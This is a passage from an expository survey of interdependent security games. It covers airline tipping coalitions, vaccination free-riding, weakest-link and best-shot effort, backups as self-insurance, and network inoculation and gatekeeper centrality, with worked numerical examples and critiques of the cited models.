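To use any of this on a real industry, a regulator needs a way to calculate what the players will do. Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, take the most general form of the model, in which costs, losses and direct risks differ between players and transfer risks differ between pairs. A player's expected cost is what it spends on protection plus its loss multiplied by the probability of suffering it, which comes from the formula given earlier for both bombs and viruses. It follows that player *i* should invest if

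*C*ᵢ/*L*ᵢ < *p*ᵢ ∏(1 − *q*ⱼᵢ)

where *q*ⱼᵢ is again the chance that harm passes from player *j* to player *i*, and the product covers the other players who do not invest. Only the ratio of cost to loss matters, not the size of either.

Finding one equilibrium without randomising is easy. Kearns and Ortiz first check whether everybody investing is an equilibrium, and then whether nobody investing is. If neither is, at least one player has a dominant strategy. A player who won't invest when all the others do will never invest, because investing is worth most then. A player who invests when nobody else does will always invest. Kearns and Ortiz fix these players' choices and repeat the check on the remaining players. Each round fixes at least one player's choice, and the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of players (O(*n*²)).

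A similar procedure can test whether a given coalition would tip the rest. It keeps the coalition's members invested, starts everyone else at no investment, and lets the others switch whenever they gain by it. If everyone ends up investing, the coalition tips the rest. Choosing which coalitions to test is harder, because 122 players can form about 5 × 10³⁶ different groups.

Finding every equilibrium is also hard in general, but Kearns and Ortiz show that it becomes manageable if transfer risk is *uniform*, meaning that each player poses the same risk to all the others (though some players may be more dangerous than others). Everyone then faces nearly the same threat, which can be measured by the chance that no unprotected player passes on any harm. A player who invests compares its own costs and direct risk with exactly this number. A player who does not invest adjusts the number slightly,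 because it poses no transfer risk to itself. The players can therefore be ranked by their willingness to invest, and every equilibrium has to follow that ranking. An algorithm only has to try the possible ways of dividing the ranking into players who invest, players who randomise and players who do not invest. Kearns and Ortiz show that there are at most *n*(*n* + 3)/2 + 1 equilibria, counting a continuous range as one, which gives a maximum of 7,626 for 122 players.

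The problem becomes hard again when players can affect some of the others but not all. Kearns and Ortiz prove that, given the choices of some players, it is *NP-complete* to decide whether any equilibrium without randomising includes those choices. This means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one. The result holds even if each player directly affects at most three others, all with the same probability. Listing all the equilibria must be at least as hard, since the full list would answer the question.

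The simple method always finds one equilibrium, so the NP-completeness result doesn't make that task hard. The result concerns the worst cases, so a particular industry may still be easy to analyse. It also doesn't cover tipping, because the NP-complete problem requires the players whose choices are given to be content with those choices, whereas the members of a tipping coalition may be investing only because somebody pays or forces them to.

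### A simulation of 122 airlines

Kearns and Ortiz applied the model to 35,362 real flight reservations made on 26 August 2002, which covered 122 airlines. They set the transfer risk between two airlines in proportion to the number of passengers who changed from one to the other.

The remaining inputs were assumptions. Kearns and Ortiz used passengers as a proxy for bags. They gave every airline a direct risk of 0.01 and a cost ratio of 0.009, so that losing a plane cost about 110 times as much as full investment in security. They called the direct risk arbitrary and hoped that it was unrealistically high. They also assumed that each airline began with a random level of investment between none and full, then repeatedly adjusted it slightly in the direction that reduced its expected cost.

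The small airlines, from the 34th busiest down, soon reached full investment, while the 13 busiest soon settled on none. Those in between took longer and could end up at either extreme. Kearns and Ortiz attribute the largest airlines' behaviour to the many bags they receive from others, which reduce the value of screening their own.

Kearns and Ortiz then ran the simulation again with the three busiest airlines forced to invest fully. All the others ended up investing fully too, whatever their starting levels. Some did so only at the end of a cascade. The fifth busiest airline, for example, had already settled on no investment and began investing only after several larger and smaller airlines had increased theirs. Kearns and Ortiz describe the top three as one tipping set among possibly many, and they do not show that it is the smallest or the cheapest.

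The simulation is good evidence that tipping can work when transfers are as uneven as they are between real airlines, but it cannot show that three airlines would have tipped the industry in 2002. With the assumed numbers, an airline invests if the chance that a bomb reaches it from elsewhere is below 10%, because 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. The busiest airlines must therefore have faced a risk of at least 10% from one another, ten times the direct risk. The bookings show which airlines exchanged the most passengers, but not how dangerous those passengers' bags were, and Kearns and Ortiz do not report the factor they used to convert passenger numbers into probabilities.

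Their formula implies that the absolute size of the probabilities matters, although they argue that only the relationship between them does. If every probability and the cost ratio were a thousand times smaller, the relationships would be the same, but the chance of a bomb arriving from elsewhere would be below 0.1% for every airline, so all 122 would invest without persuasion.

### When tipping fails

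Tipping is unlikely when the events are rare. A coalition can raise an outsider's threshold only by removing the effect of other players' neglect, and with the realistic bombing risks considered earlier, that effect was a fifth of a cent per trip. Almost any airline would therefore be willing to screen from the start or unwilling whatever the others did. If losses are fully additive, other players' neglect has no effect on the threshold, and Kunreuther and Heal prove that no coalition can tip anyone.

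Some players also have too little at stake to be tipped. Others' choices affect a player's threshold in proportion to its own direct risk, so a player with almost no direct risk will hardly respond, as Heal and Kunreuther point out. In an example they adapt from Kearns, every computer in an office is connected to a shared disk, and an intruder who gets into any one computer can erase the disk. Users who keep nothing valuable on the disk have little reason to be careful, however careful their colleagues are. Any one of these users can still undo everyone else's precautions, so the organisation may have to keep paying or compelling them to be careful.

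Kunreuther and Heal's model assumes that players know each other's costs, and tipping is harder when they don't. In the case with two airlines and a cost of 190, the second airline should follow only if it thinks the first is more likely than not to be screening. Unless it can see the first airline's scanners at work, it needs to know that airline's costs to judge whether the subsidy was large enough. A regulator that knows only that the cost is between 180 and 200 must also offer about 20 to be sure of success, twice what is needed at 190. Cascades require still more knowledge. If airline 2's screening cost is 95, it follows only if it sees or correctly predicts that airline 1 has followed airline 3.

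Tipping fails completely when protection choices are strategic substitutes. Suppose the two airlines could screen every bag, including transferred ones, for 240. Screening would be worth 280 to an airline if the other did not screen and 200 if it did, so in equilibrium exactly one would screen. If a regulator paid the other airline just over 40 to screen as well, the first would be spending 240 to save 200 and would stop, so the subsidy would only change which airline screened.

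## When do players free-ride on others' protection?

When airlines can screen only their own passengers' bags, each is more willing to pay for screening if its partner also screens. If they can instead screen every bag, and nothing else changes, each is more willing to pay when its partner does not screen.

Kunreuther and Heal cover both cases with one model. If *X* is again the loss that a player expects from others, staying unprotected costs *pL* + (1 − *p*)*X*, partial protection costs *c* + *X*, and complete protection costs just *c*. Subtracting gives the most that each kind is worth:

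partial protection: *p*(*L* − *X*)

complete protection: *pL* + (1 − *p*)*X*

When another player takes up protection, *X* falls, which makes partial protection more valuable relative to no protection and complete protection less valuable. A player with partial protection gains the full reduction in *X*, while an unprotected player gains only 1 − *p* of it because damage is not additive. A player with complete protection gains nothing because they already faced no indirect risk.

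Most real protection is somewhere in between. If screening also catches a share *r* of transferred bombs, it is worth *pL* + (*r* − *p*)*X*, and choices are complements only if *r* is below *p*. In the airline example, where *p* is 0.2, screening that catches more than a fifth of transferred bombs makes the choices substitutes. With a direct risk of two in a million, catching one transferred bomb in 100,000 would be enough. Complementarity between airlines is therefore fragile. This calculation assumes that *r* doesn't depend on how many others are protected, an assumption that is often false for infections. In *The Vaccination Game*, Heal and Kunreuther (2005) found that a vaccine that sometimes fails can turn substitutes into complements, which makes tipping possible.

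### Why identical people choose differently

Kunreuther and Heal's main example of complete protection is a vaccine that always works. Two people each decide whether to get it, at a cost *c* that includes money, worry and side effects. Each has a probability *p* of catching the disease from the environment, as people can with cholera, and a further risk *q* of catching it from the other person if neither is vaccinated. Nobody catches it twice. With the airline numbers (*p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000), the vaccine is worth 200 to each person if the other is vaccinated and 280 if not.

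| Cost of the vaccine | Who has it in equilibrium | What would cost them least in total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | Both | Both |
| 200 to 280 | One | One |
| 280 to 360 | Neither | One |
| Above 360 | Neither | Neither |

At a cost of 240, one of two identical people has the vaccine and the other does not. They can both be right because the vaccine's benefit depends on whether a person's neighbour is protected. It saves the vaccinated person 280 because her neighbour is unprotected, but it would save the other person only 200 because his neighbour is protected. With partial protection, the same comparison ruled out unequal choices among identical airlines.

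In a larger group of identical people, the vaccine is worth less to each person as more of the others have it, so uptake stops when the next person would save less than the vaccine costs. This determines how many people get vaccinated but not which ones. Kunreuther and Heal write that games of complete protection have only one equilibrium, but their own two-person game has three when the vaccine costs 240. In two of them, one person gets vaccinated and the other doesn't. In the third, each gets vaccinated with probability 1/2, which costs the pair 480 on average, compared with 440 in the other two.

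Kunreuther and Heal also claim that when only one person is vaccinated, requiring the other to get the vaccine would lower the total cost. But under their own payoffs, this would raise the total. If the vaccine costs 240, for example, the total rises from 440 to 480. They seem to have mistakenly counted a possible infection from the vaccinated neighbour, who cannot infect anyone, in the unprotected person's costs. With two people, there is too little vaccination only when the vaccine costs between 280 and 360. At 300, for example, neither gets vaccinated, although vaccinating one of them would save the pair 360.

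Free-riding does more damage in larger groups, because each vaccination protects more people who don't pay for it. Suppose there are three people, each can infect each of the others with probability 0.1, and the vaccine costs 300. In equilibrium, one person is vaccinated and the total cost is 860. If two were vaccinated, the total would be 800. Amann and Alyousuf describe inefficient coverage as a robust finding of research on vaccination games, and the two-person game is best seen as a special case.

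Some diseases cannot be caught from the environment, and Kunreuther and Heal give smallpox as an example. If everyone else were vaccinated against such a disease, the last person would be at no risk, so voluntary vaccination could never reach everyone if it cost anything. But eradication may not require vaccinating everyone, and Heal and Kunreuther derive a condition under which voluntary vaccination would eradicate the disease.

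### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Players can also produce protection jointly, as when several administrators maintain one computer system. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) adapted three cases from earlier work on public goods by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts in the *total-effort* case, on the lowest effort in the *weakest-link* case, and on the highest effort in the *best-shot* case. The shops' yard with two gates was a weakest-link case, and the yard with one gate was a best-shot case.

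Varian gives player *i* the payoff

*v*ᵢ*P*(*F*) − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the player's effort, *c*ᵢ its unit cost, *v*ᵢ the value of a working system to that player, and *F* the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts. *P* is the probability that the system works, and each extra unit of *F* adds less to it.

Suppose a working system is worth 0.6 to Ann and 0.8 to Ben, a unit of effort costs either of them 1, and *P* is the square root of *F*. Working alone, Ann would choose an effort of 0.09, and the system would work 30% of the time. Ben would choose 0.16, and it would work 40% of the time.

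| Case | Who works in equilibrium | Chance that the system works | Chance at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Ben | 40% | 70% |
| Weakest link | Both, equally | Anything from 0 to 30% | 35% |
| Best shot | Either Ann or Ben | 30% if Ann, 40% if Ben | 70% |

In the total-effort case, Ben raises the total to 0.16 whenever Ann does less than that. Ann would stop at 0.09 even if she were alone, so she does nothing. The optimal total is much higher because it counts the value to both of them. Varian adds that the person whose effort costs more may do the work. If Ann's effort cost slightly less than Ben's, she should do all of it, but Ben would still do it in equilibrium because he gains more per unit of cost.

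In the weakest-link case, effort beyond the other person's is wasted, so each matches the other up to the point where Ann would stop even if Ben did more. The optimum is also lower than in the other two cases, because every improvement takes more effort from both people. If Ann and Ben were identical, the highest equilibrium would be optimal, and the only problem would be reaching it. Varian expects players to reach it because they all prefer it, and shows that it is the only equilibrium if one player moves first and the other sees that player's choice.

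That expectation is reasonable with two players but not with a large group. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, point out that someone in a large group is likely to fail even if each player has only a small chance of failing. If each of 100 players has a 1% chance of making no effort, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make none, which wastes everyone else's effort.

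The best-shot case also has an equilibrium in which only Ann works, although Varian treats it as equivalent to the total-effort case, in which only Ben works. Once Ann has brought the chance of a working system to 30%, Ben gains 0.08 if it rises to 40%. In the total-effort case, he need only add 0.07 to her effort, so he does. In the best-shot case, he would have to supply the full 0.16 himself, so he leaves the work to her. In this example, Ben would be certain to do the work only if he valued a working system more than twice as much as Ann did.

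When players are identical, total effort in equilibrium stays the same as the group grows, while the optimal amount rises. When their costs differ, larger groups tend to be more reliable in the total-effort case, where reliability depends on the player with the lowest cost, and less reliable in the weakest-link case, where it depends on the player with the highest cost.

### Free-riding by degrees

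Free-riding need not mean doing nothing. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, analyse a game in which two players each run an independent safeguard, and the system is safe if at least one safeguard works. It resembles the best-shot case, except that either safeguard may fail. The players choose the probabilities *x* and *y* that their safeguards work, so the system is safe with probability *x* + *y* − *xy*. The first player's payoff is

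*V*(*x* + *y* − *xy*) − *cx*²/2

where *V* is the value of a safe system and *c* sets the cost of a better safeguard. A slightly higher *x* brings a benefit of *V*(1 − *y*) per unit, because it matters only when the other safeguard fails, and costs *cx* per unit. The best response is therefore

*x* = (*V*/*c*)(1 − *y*)

up to a maximum of 1. The choices are substitutes, since *x* falls as *y* rises.

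Let *V* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, *x* = 0.5(1 − *x*), so each player chooses 1/3. The system is safe with probability 5/9, and each player's payoff is 5/18 − 1/18, or about 0.222. If they agreed on a common level, they would maximise 0.5(2*x* − *x*²) − *x*²/2, which gives *x* = 1/2. The system would then be safe with probability 3/4, and each would get 0.25. But each could gain by breaking the agreement. If one chose 1/2, the other would do best to choose 1/4 and would get about 0.281.

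Players would do better if they expected no help from each other. A player who assumes that *y* = 0 chooses *V*/*c*, which here is 1/2, so two players who both assume this would reach the symmetric optimum by accident. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that this assumption leaves both players better off than in equilibrium as long as *V*/*c* is below about 0.78. Above that level, they spend so much that they would be better off free-riding. If *V* is greater than *c*, there are also two equilibria in which one player makes its safeguard perfect and the other does nothing.

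### Backups as an alternative

Players may be able to reduce their own losses without making anyone else safer. Grossklags and colleagues call this *self-insurance*, and their main example is a backup, which reduces the damage from an attack but does nothing to prevent one. Each player chooses a level of protection *e* and a level of self-insurance *s*, both between 0 and 1, to maximise

*M* − *pL*(1 − *s*)(1 − *H*) − *be* − *cs*

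Here *M* is the player's initial wealth, *p* the probability of an attack, *b* the cost of full protection and *c* now the cost of full self-insurance. *H* is the joint level of protection, which can be the average, lowest or highest level that the players choose.

Having backups available can make everyone worse off. Suppose that two players depend on their average protection, that each expects to lose 100 without any, and that full protection costs 40. A player's own protection saves it 50 whatever the other does, so both protect themselves and each pays 40. Now suppose they can also buy backups for 70. If one player relies on backups and has no protection, the other would face a total of 90 by protecting itself, 40 for protection plus an expected loss of 50, so it does better to buy backups too. Both protecting is still an equilibrium, but both buying backups is now another, in which each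 pays 70.

In the weakest-link version with the same numbers, players keep protecting themselves only if they all start with a protection level above 1/2. Otherwise they turn to backups. The general threshold is (*pL* − *c*)/(*pL* − *b*), so cheaper backups make joint protection harder to sustain. Grossklags and colleagues are more positive about self-insurance here because it gives players an alternative when they can't rely on one another. Backups limit the damage after joint protection fails, but they can also make that failure more likely.

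For the best-shot version, Grossklags and colleagues report that identical players have no equilibrium with protection, because they assume that all players adjust at the same moment and so start and stop protecting themselves together. But if protection costs less than both backups and the expected loss, there is a Nash equilibrium in which one player protects itself and all the others free-ride. They do find this equilibrium when the players differ.

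In a *weakest-target* game, an attacker hits only the players with the lowest protection. In one version, the attack always succeeds, and there is no equilibrium unless players randomise. Each player wants to be slightly better protected than the lowest, but if everyone reaches the maximum, they are all attacked anyway and might as well spend nothing. In the other version, protection can stop the attack, and everyone choosing full protection is an equilibrium if protection costs no more than self-insurance. If protection costs 40 and self-insurance costs 70, ten players would spend 400 in total. They would spend far less if one player self-insured, for example with backups, and served as the target while the others bought just enough protection to be less attractive. Players spend too much because each player's protection diverts the attack to somebody else.

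### Strong and weak protection on a network

In a large network, the same players can face both a coordination problem and free-riding. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) uses a model that Lelarge developed with Bolot in 2008. Protection removes a computer's direct risk. An infected computer infects each unprotected neighbour with probability *q*⁺ and each protected neighbour with a lower probability *q*. If *q* is zero, Lelarge calls the protection *strong*, meaning complete. If *q* is above zero, he calls it *weak*, and a protected computer can still catch the infection and pass it on.

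In his examples, computers have ten neighbours on average, the direct risk is 1% and *q*⁺ is 0.5. For weak protection he sets *q* to 0.1. If an infection costs its victim 100, his formulas give these values for protection:

| Share of computers protected | Value of strong protection | Value of weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 36 |
| 50% | 89 | 45 |
| 80% | 14 | 53 |
| 96% | 1 | 45 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

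Strong protection becomes less valuable as more owners buy it, however many already have it, so owners free-ride but face no coordination problem. When it costs 45, about 74% of owners buy it. Total cost would be lowest if about 82% bought it, which would reduce the average cost per owner from 45 to about 38.

As more computers get weak protection, the value of that protection first rises and then falls. When no other computer is protected, a protected computer has so many infected neighbours that it still has a 63% chance of infection. This falls to 39% when 80% of computers are protected, while the risk to an unprotected computer falls only from 99% to 92%. The early growth in protection therefore helps protected owners more than unprotected ones. Once nearly everyone is protected, the infection hardly spreads, and even an unprotected computer is fairly safe.

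When weak protection costs 45, there are two stable equilibria. In one, nobody buys it and each owner expects to lose 99. In the other, about 96% buy it and the average cost, including infections, is 63. An unstable equilibrium at about 51% acts as a *critical mass*. Demand grows towards 96% if owners expect more than that share to buy protection, and falls to zero if they expect less. Even the better equilibrium is not optimal, because if everyone bought protection, the infection would die out and each owner would pay only 45. But universal protection is not an equilibrium, because protection would then be worth only 1 to an owner, who could save 45 by giving it up.

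Lelarge calls incentives *aligned* when choices are strategic complements, and concludes that alignment typically brings a coordination problem with a very high price of anarchy. At a cost of 45, the price of anarchy is about 2.2 for weak protection and 1.2 for strong. Alignment may not bring a coordination problem when owners have different amounts to lose. In that case, Lelarge's theorem requires incentives to be aligned when few owners are protected. It also requires a further condition, such as a steep initial rise in the incentive or many owners with losses close to the maximum. If losses in the example ranged evenly from 0 to 100, the most the next buyer would pay would fall steadily from 36 when nobody was protected to 22 when half were. There would then be only one equilibrium at any cost, even though incentives were aligned over most of the range.

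### Does a positive externality mean too little protection?

Protection has a positive externality when one player's protection makes others safer, whether or not they are protected themselves. This alone doesn't determine whether players will free-ride. As Lelarge explains, the others will want more protection if protected players gain more from the externality than unprotected players do, and less if unprotected players gain more.

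If protection never harms anyone else, an equilibrium can't involve one kind of overinvestment. No player would gain if some players spent less than in equilibrium and none spent more. A player can't gain by cutting its own spending, because it was already making a best response, and it can't gain from others' cuts, because their protection did it no harm.

We can conclude that there is too little protection only if two further conditions hold. Players must be able to raise their spending slightly, and a slight rise by at least one of them must make someone else strictly safer. In equilibrium, that player's own benefit from the last pound spent equals its cost, so any benefit to others is a net gain. This is why both players in the safeguards game, who each choose 1/3, should choose more.

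The argument fails when spending is all or nothing. At a vaccine cost of 240, the second person's vaccination would help nobody else, and the equilibrium is already optimal. The argument also fails for identical players at the highest weakest-link equilibrium, where one player raising their effort alone helps nobody. Lower weakest-link equilibria have too little protection, but players gain only if they raise their efforts together.

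Total spending may be too high even when a small increase would help, because the wrong players are paying. In Jackson and Zenou's star example, the four outer nodes may all pay, although payment by the centre alone would be enough and would cost a quarter as much. This problem doesn't arise in Lelarge's model, which is partly why he can prove that a planner would always want a larger share of owners to buy protection. His owners differ only in how much they have to lose, and those with the most to lose buy first, both in equilibrium and in the planner's solution.

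## How does a player's place in the network change what it invests?

On a network with a centre, or with a bridge between two groups, it matters which nodes have protection, not just how many. This is easiest to see when the network is fixed and the attack is *random*, meaning that where it starts does not depend on anyone's protection.

### The inoculation game

*Inoculation Strategies for Victims of Viruses* (Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy, 2005) analyses a game between the owners of *n* networked computers. Each owner either pays *C* to *immunise* their node, which protects it completely and stops the virus from spreading through it, or risks losing *L* if the node is infected. A virus then starts at a random node. If that node is unprotected, the virus infects it and every node it can reach without passing through an immunised one. The immunised nodes therefore divide the rest of the network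 into *vulnerable regions*, connected groups of unprotected nodes in which an attack on one infects them all.

A node in a region of *k* nodes has a *k*/*n* chance of infection, so it expects to lose *kL*/*n*. Immunisation is worthwhile if the region has more than

*t* = *Cn*/*L*

nodes. The choices form an equilibrium without randomising if no region has more than *t* nodes and every immunised node would be in a region of at least *t* nodes if it gave up its protection. With 100 nodes, a loss of 100 and a cost of 20, for example, owners tolerate regions of up to 20 nodes.

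The threshold is higher than is best for society. Each of the *k* nodes in a region expects to lose *kL*/*n*, so the region's total expected loss is *k*²*L*/*n*. If one node becomes immune and the others stay connected, the total falls to (*k* − 1)²*L*/*n*, a saving of (2*k* − 1)*L*/*n*. The immune node gets only *kL*/*n* of that saving, about half. At the social optimum, a region of two or more nodes can therefore have at most (*t* + 1)/2 nodes, which in the example means 10 instead of 20.

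If immunising the node splits the region, the others gain much more, but the node's own gain is still *kL*/*n*. A hub and a node at the edge of the same region therefore have the same incentive to invest, although immunising the hub may be far more useful.

On a star network, individual choices can lead to a total cost far above the minimum. Suppose a star has 100 nodes, and immunisation and infection each cost 100. If nobody is immune, any attack infects everyone, so each owner loses 100 and would save nothing by paying 100 for immunisation. This is therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of 10,000. Immunising only the centre would cost 100 and leave 99 isolated nodes with an expected loss of 1 each, for a total of 199. The price of anarchy is about 50, and for a star of *n* nodes it is *n*²/(2*n* − 1), or roughly *n*/2. Aspnes and colleagues show that no network's price of anarchy exceeds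 this by more than a constant factor.

The result does not depend on the owners being exactly indifferent, as they are in this example. If immunisation costs 50, only the centre pays in one equilibrium, and the total cost is 149. In another, 50 outer nodes pay while the centre and the other 49 outer nodes stay unprotected, and the total cost is 5,000. If immunisation costs slightly more than 100, nobody pays in any equilibrium, because no infection could cost an owner that much.

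### Which networks have the most to lose?

With the same costs of 100, no immunisation is also an equilibrium on a ring or a clique of 100 nodes, but the amount a planner could save differs.

| Network | Worst equilibrium | Optimum | Nodes immunised at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 10,000 | 199 | The centre | 50.3 |
| Ring | 10,000 | 1,810 | 10, evenly spaced | 5.5 |
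| Clique | 10,000 | 7,500 | Any 50 | 1.3 |

DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, prove that the price of anarchy is at most of order √(*n*Δ), where Δ is the highest degree of any node, and construct networks that reach this limit. Immunising a node with Δ neighbours can create at most Δ separate regions, so even a planner has to immunise many nodes on a network without hubs.

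High degree alone does not make the price of anarchy high, since immunising one node of a clique leaves the others connected. For well-connected random networks, DiCicco and colleagues show that the price of anarchy stays below a constant however large the network grows. This bound is not reassuring, because the ratio is low only when the optimum also has a high social cost.

The result for the star also depends on how infection spreads. If the attack starts at two nodes and each further infection requires two infected neighbours, an outer node can be infected only by a direct attack, because it has just one neighbour. DiCicco and colleagues find that the star's price of anarchy then no longer grows with the size of the network. But they describe another network, with two linked hubs each connected to all the other nodes, where the price of anarchy still grows in proportion to *n*.

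### Easy to settle, hard to optimise

Aspnes and colleagues prove that if owners switch strategies one at a time, each to reduce its own cost, they reach an equilibrium after at most 2*n* switches. The proof uses the number of nodes in regions larger than *t* minus the number in the other regions. This difference is always between −*n* and *n*, and every switch lowers it by at least 1.

Finding the best or worst equilibrium is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems from the discussion of tipping. If *t* is between 1 and 2, for example, no two unprotected nodes can be neighbours in equilibrium, so the immunised nodes must include at least one end of every link. The best equilibrium does this with as few nodes as possible, and finding such a smallest set is a well-known NP-hard problem called *vertex cover*.

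Computing the social optimum is NP-hard as well. Aspnes and colleagues give a faster method whose total cost is at most on the order of (log *n*)² times the optimum. It searches for a few nodes whose removal would make the sum of the squared region sizes small. On a large star, a planner using this method can still do much better than the worst equilibrium.

### Choosing how much to invest

Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, let players invest by degrees. Player *i* chooses a number *q*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it turns out to be immune. This is immunisation that works only some of the time. The player's probability of infection is

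(1 − *q*ᵢ)*R*ᵢ

where *R*ᵢ is the chance that infection arrives, either because the attack starts at player *i* or because it gets there through nodes that are not immune. *R*ᵢ depends on the network and on everyone else's investment, but not on *q*ᵢ.

If an infection costs 1 and investment costs *c*(*q*ᵢ), the player does best where

*c*′(*q*ᵢ) = *R*ᵢ

The left side is the marginal cost, the cost per unit of investing slightly more. *R*ᵢ falls when others invest more, so investments are strategic substitutes, as they usually are with complete protection.

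To measure the externality, Acemoglu and colleagues split the chance that infection arrives at another player *j* into two parts:

*R*ⱼ = *R*ⱼ(without *i*) + (1 − *q*ᵢ)*Q*ⱼᵢ

The first part is what the chance would be if player *i* were not in the network. *Q*ⱼᵢ is the chance that infection reaches *j* only by routes through *i*, given that *i* is not immune. Player *i* can affect only the second part. At the social optimum,

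*c*′(*q*ᵢ) = *R*ᵢ + Σ(1 − *q*ⱼ)*Q*ⱼᵢ

where the sum covers all the other players. In equilibrium, player *i* ignores this sum.

### A line of three nodes

Take three nodes in a line, with an equal chance of attack at each, and let investment cost *q*², so that its marginal cost is 2*q*. Call the centre's investment *y* and each end's investment *x*. Infection arrives at the centre if the attack starts there or at an end that is not immune. It arrives at an end if the attack starts there, if it starts at the centre and the centre is not immune, or if it starts at the other end and neither that end nor the centre is immune. In equilibrium, therefore,

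2*y* = [1 + 2(1 − *x*)]/3

2*x* = [1 + (1 − *y*) + (1 − *y*)(1 − *x*)]/3

At the optimum, each condition also includes the benefit to the other two players:

2*y* = [1 + 2(1 − *x*)]/3 + 2(1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/3

2*x* = [1 + (1 − *y*) + (1 − *y*)(1 − *x*)]/3 + (1 − *y*)(2 − *x*)/3

Solving each pair gives these results:

| | Equilibrium | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Centre's investment | 0.388 | 0.849 |
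| Each end's investment | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Expected number of infections | 1.368 | 0.754 |
| Total spending on protection | 0.377 | 0.850 |
| Centre's cost, including its risk | 0.625 | 0.846 |
| Each end's cost, including its risk | 0.560 | 0.379 |

The centre invests less than half the optimal amount because it ignores the benefit to the ends of blocking infections between them. This leaves the ends more exposed, so they invest about a third more than is optimal.

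Telling the ends to invest less would still be a mistake while the centre invests only 0.388, because a little more investment by either end would also protect the other two players and reduce the total cost. The ends invest too much only compared with a plan in which the centre invests 0.849. That plan would raise the centre's cost by 0.221, so the centre would need compensation. Each end would save 0.181, so together they could cover the centre's loss.

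The ends overinvest only if investment costs less than about 1.2*q*². If it costs 10*q*², all three players invest about 0.048 in equilibrium, while the optimum is 0.107 for the centre and 0.074 for each end. At that cost, even a centre that invested the optimal amount would probably not be immune, so the ends need protection of their own.

### Being guarded and guarding others

On a larger network, Acemoglu and colleagues describe a player's position by its *gatekeepers*. Node *j* is a gatekeeper between *i* and *k* if every path between them includes *j*. (A node counts as a gatekeeper between itself and any other node.) The protection that *j* gives *i* is the share of all nodes from which *j* guards *i* in this way. Two measures follow from it:

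- A node's *protection centrality* is the total protection it gets from all the other nodes.
- Its *gatekeeping centrality* is the total protection it gives to all nodes, counting 1 for itself.

On the three-node line, the centre guards each end against two nodes, and the other end guards it against one. Each end therefore has a protection centrality of 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, while the centre's is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Gatekeeping centrality is 7/3 for the centre and 5/3 for each end.

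These measures predict investment when protection is expensive enough to keep everyone's investment small. Let α be the rate at which marginal cost rises from zero, which is 20 when investment costs 10*q*². For a player with protection centrality *a*ᵢ and gatekeeping centrality *s*ᵢ, Acemoglu and colleagues' results give approximately

equilibrium: (1/α)(1 − *a*ᵢ/α)

optimum: *s*ᵢ/α

The second formula leaves out a smaller correction. When α is large, *a*ᵢ/α is small, so a player's place in the network has little effect on what it invests in equilibrium, but it has a large effect on what it invests at the optimum. With a cost of 10*q*², the centre of the line invests only about 2% more than the ends in equilibrium, and 45% more at the optimum.

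On a tree, protection centrality is the sum of a node's distances to all the others, divided by *n*, so the players nearest the middle invest most. Gatekeeping centrality ranks nodes by how many pairs of nodes they separate. Often the same node comes first on both measures, as the centre of a star does, but the two can differ. Suppose a bridge node connects two hubs, each with three outer nodes. The bridge is closest to the other nodes overall, so it invests most in equilibrium. Each hub should invest more than the bridge, because immunising a hub also separates its three outer nodes from one another.

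Extra links can remove gatekeepers. On a ring, infection can go round an immune node in the other direction, so it takes two immune nodes to protect a third from the rest. When investments are small, players on a ring of four therefore invest about as much as players in a clique of four. But when each link transmits the infection only some of the time, Acemoglu and colleagues find that players invest roughly in proportion to the expected share of the network from which an infection would reach them if nobody were immune. Players in a clique then invest more than players on a ring, because infection has more routes to each of them.

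Acemoglu and colleagues compared their formulas for equilibrium investment with exact solutions on stars, rings and other networks, for values of α from 5 to 100. The two differed only slightly. The formulas are less useful when protection is cheap. With a cost of *q*², α is only 2, and the short formula for the optimum gives the centre of the line an investment of 7/6, above the maximum possible value of 1.

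### Can random attack cause overinvestment?

The same economists, Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, made stronger claims about overinvestment in a 2013 draft, *Network Security and Contagion*. They argued that when some players underinvest, others may invest so much in response that there are fewer infections in equilibrium than at the optimum. In their main example, a star of five nodes, the centre invests 0.2 and the outer nodes each invest 1, which guarantees their immunity. The draft reports 0.16 expected infections in this equilibrium and 0.64 at the optimum.

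The example fails with the cost function printed in the draft, *q*²(2.9 − 1.33*q*)/5. If the other players invest as described, infection reaches an outer node with probability 0.36. Investing 1 costs that node 0.314, but investing 0.45 would reduce its total cost, including the remaining risk, to about 0.291. The node would therefore invest less, so this is not an equilibrium. The function also violates the draft's assumption that marginal cost always rises with investment, because marginal cost starts to fall once investment passes about 0.73.

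A second example, with three nodes in a ring, has the same flaw. Two of the players invest 8/9, where marginal cost equals marginal benefit. But marginal cost is falling at that point, so each of them would do better by investing slightly more or slightly less.

By contrast, the draft also shows that expected infections on a tree are at least as high in equilibrium as at the optimum if *c*′(*q*)(1 − *q*) always rises with *q*. Under this condition, a player who faces more danger from others invests more, but not enough to end up safer than before. The theorem covers total infections, so it doesn't rule out overinvestment by individual players.

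The 2016 article makes a weaker claim than the draft about random attack. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every player underinvests if α is large enough, and they mention in a footnote that one player's underinvestment could still lead others to overinvest. The overinvestment they emphasise arises when attackers choose their targets. The line with a cost of *q*² supports the footnote, since the players at its ends overinvest under random attack. But it doesn't support the draft's stronger claim, because equilibrium has more infections than the optimum, and total spending is less than half the optimal amount.

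### Players with many links

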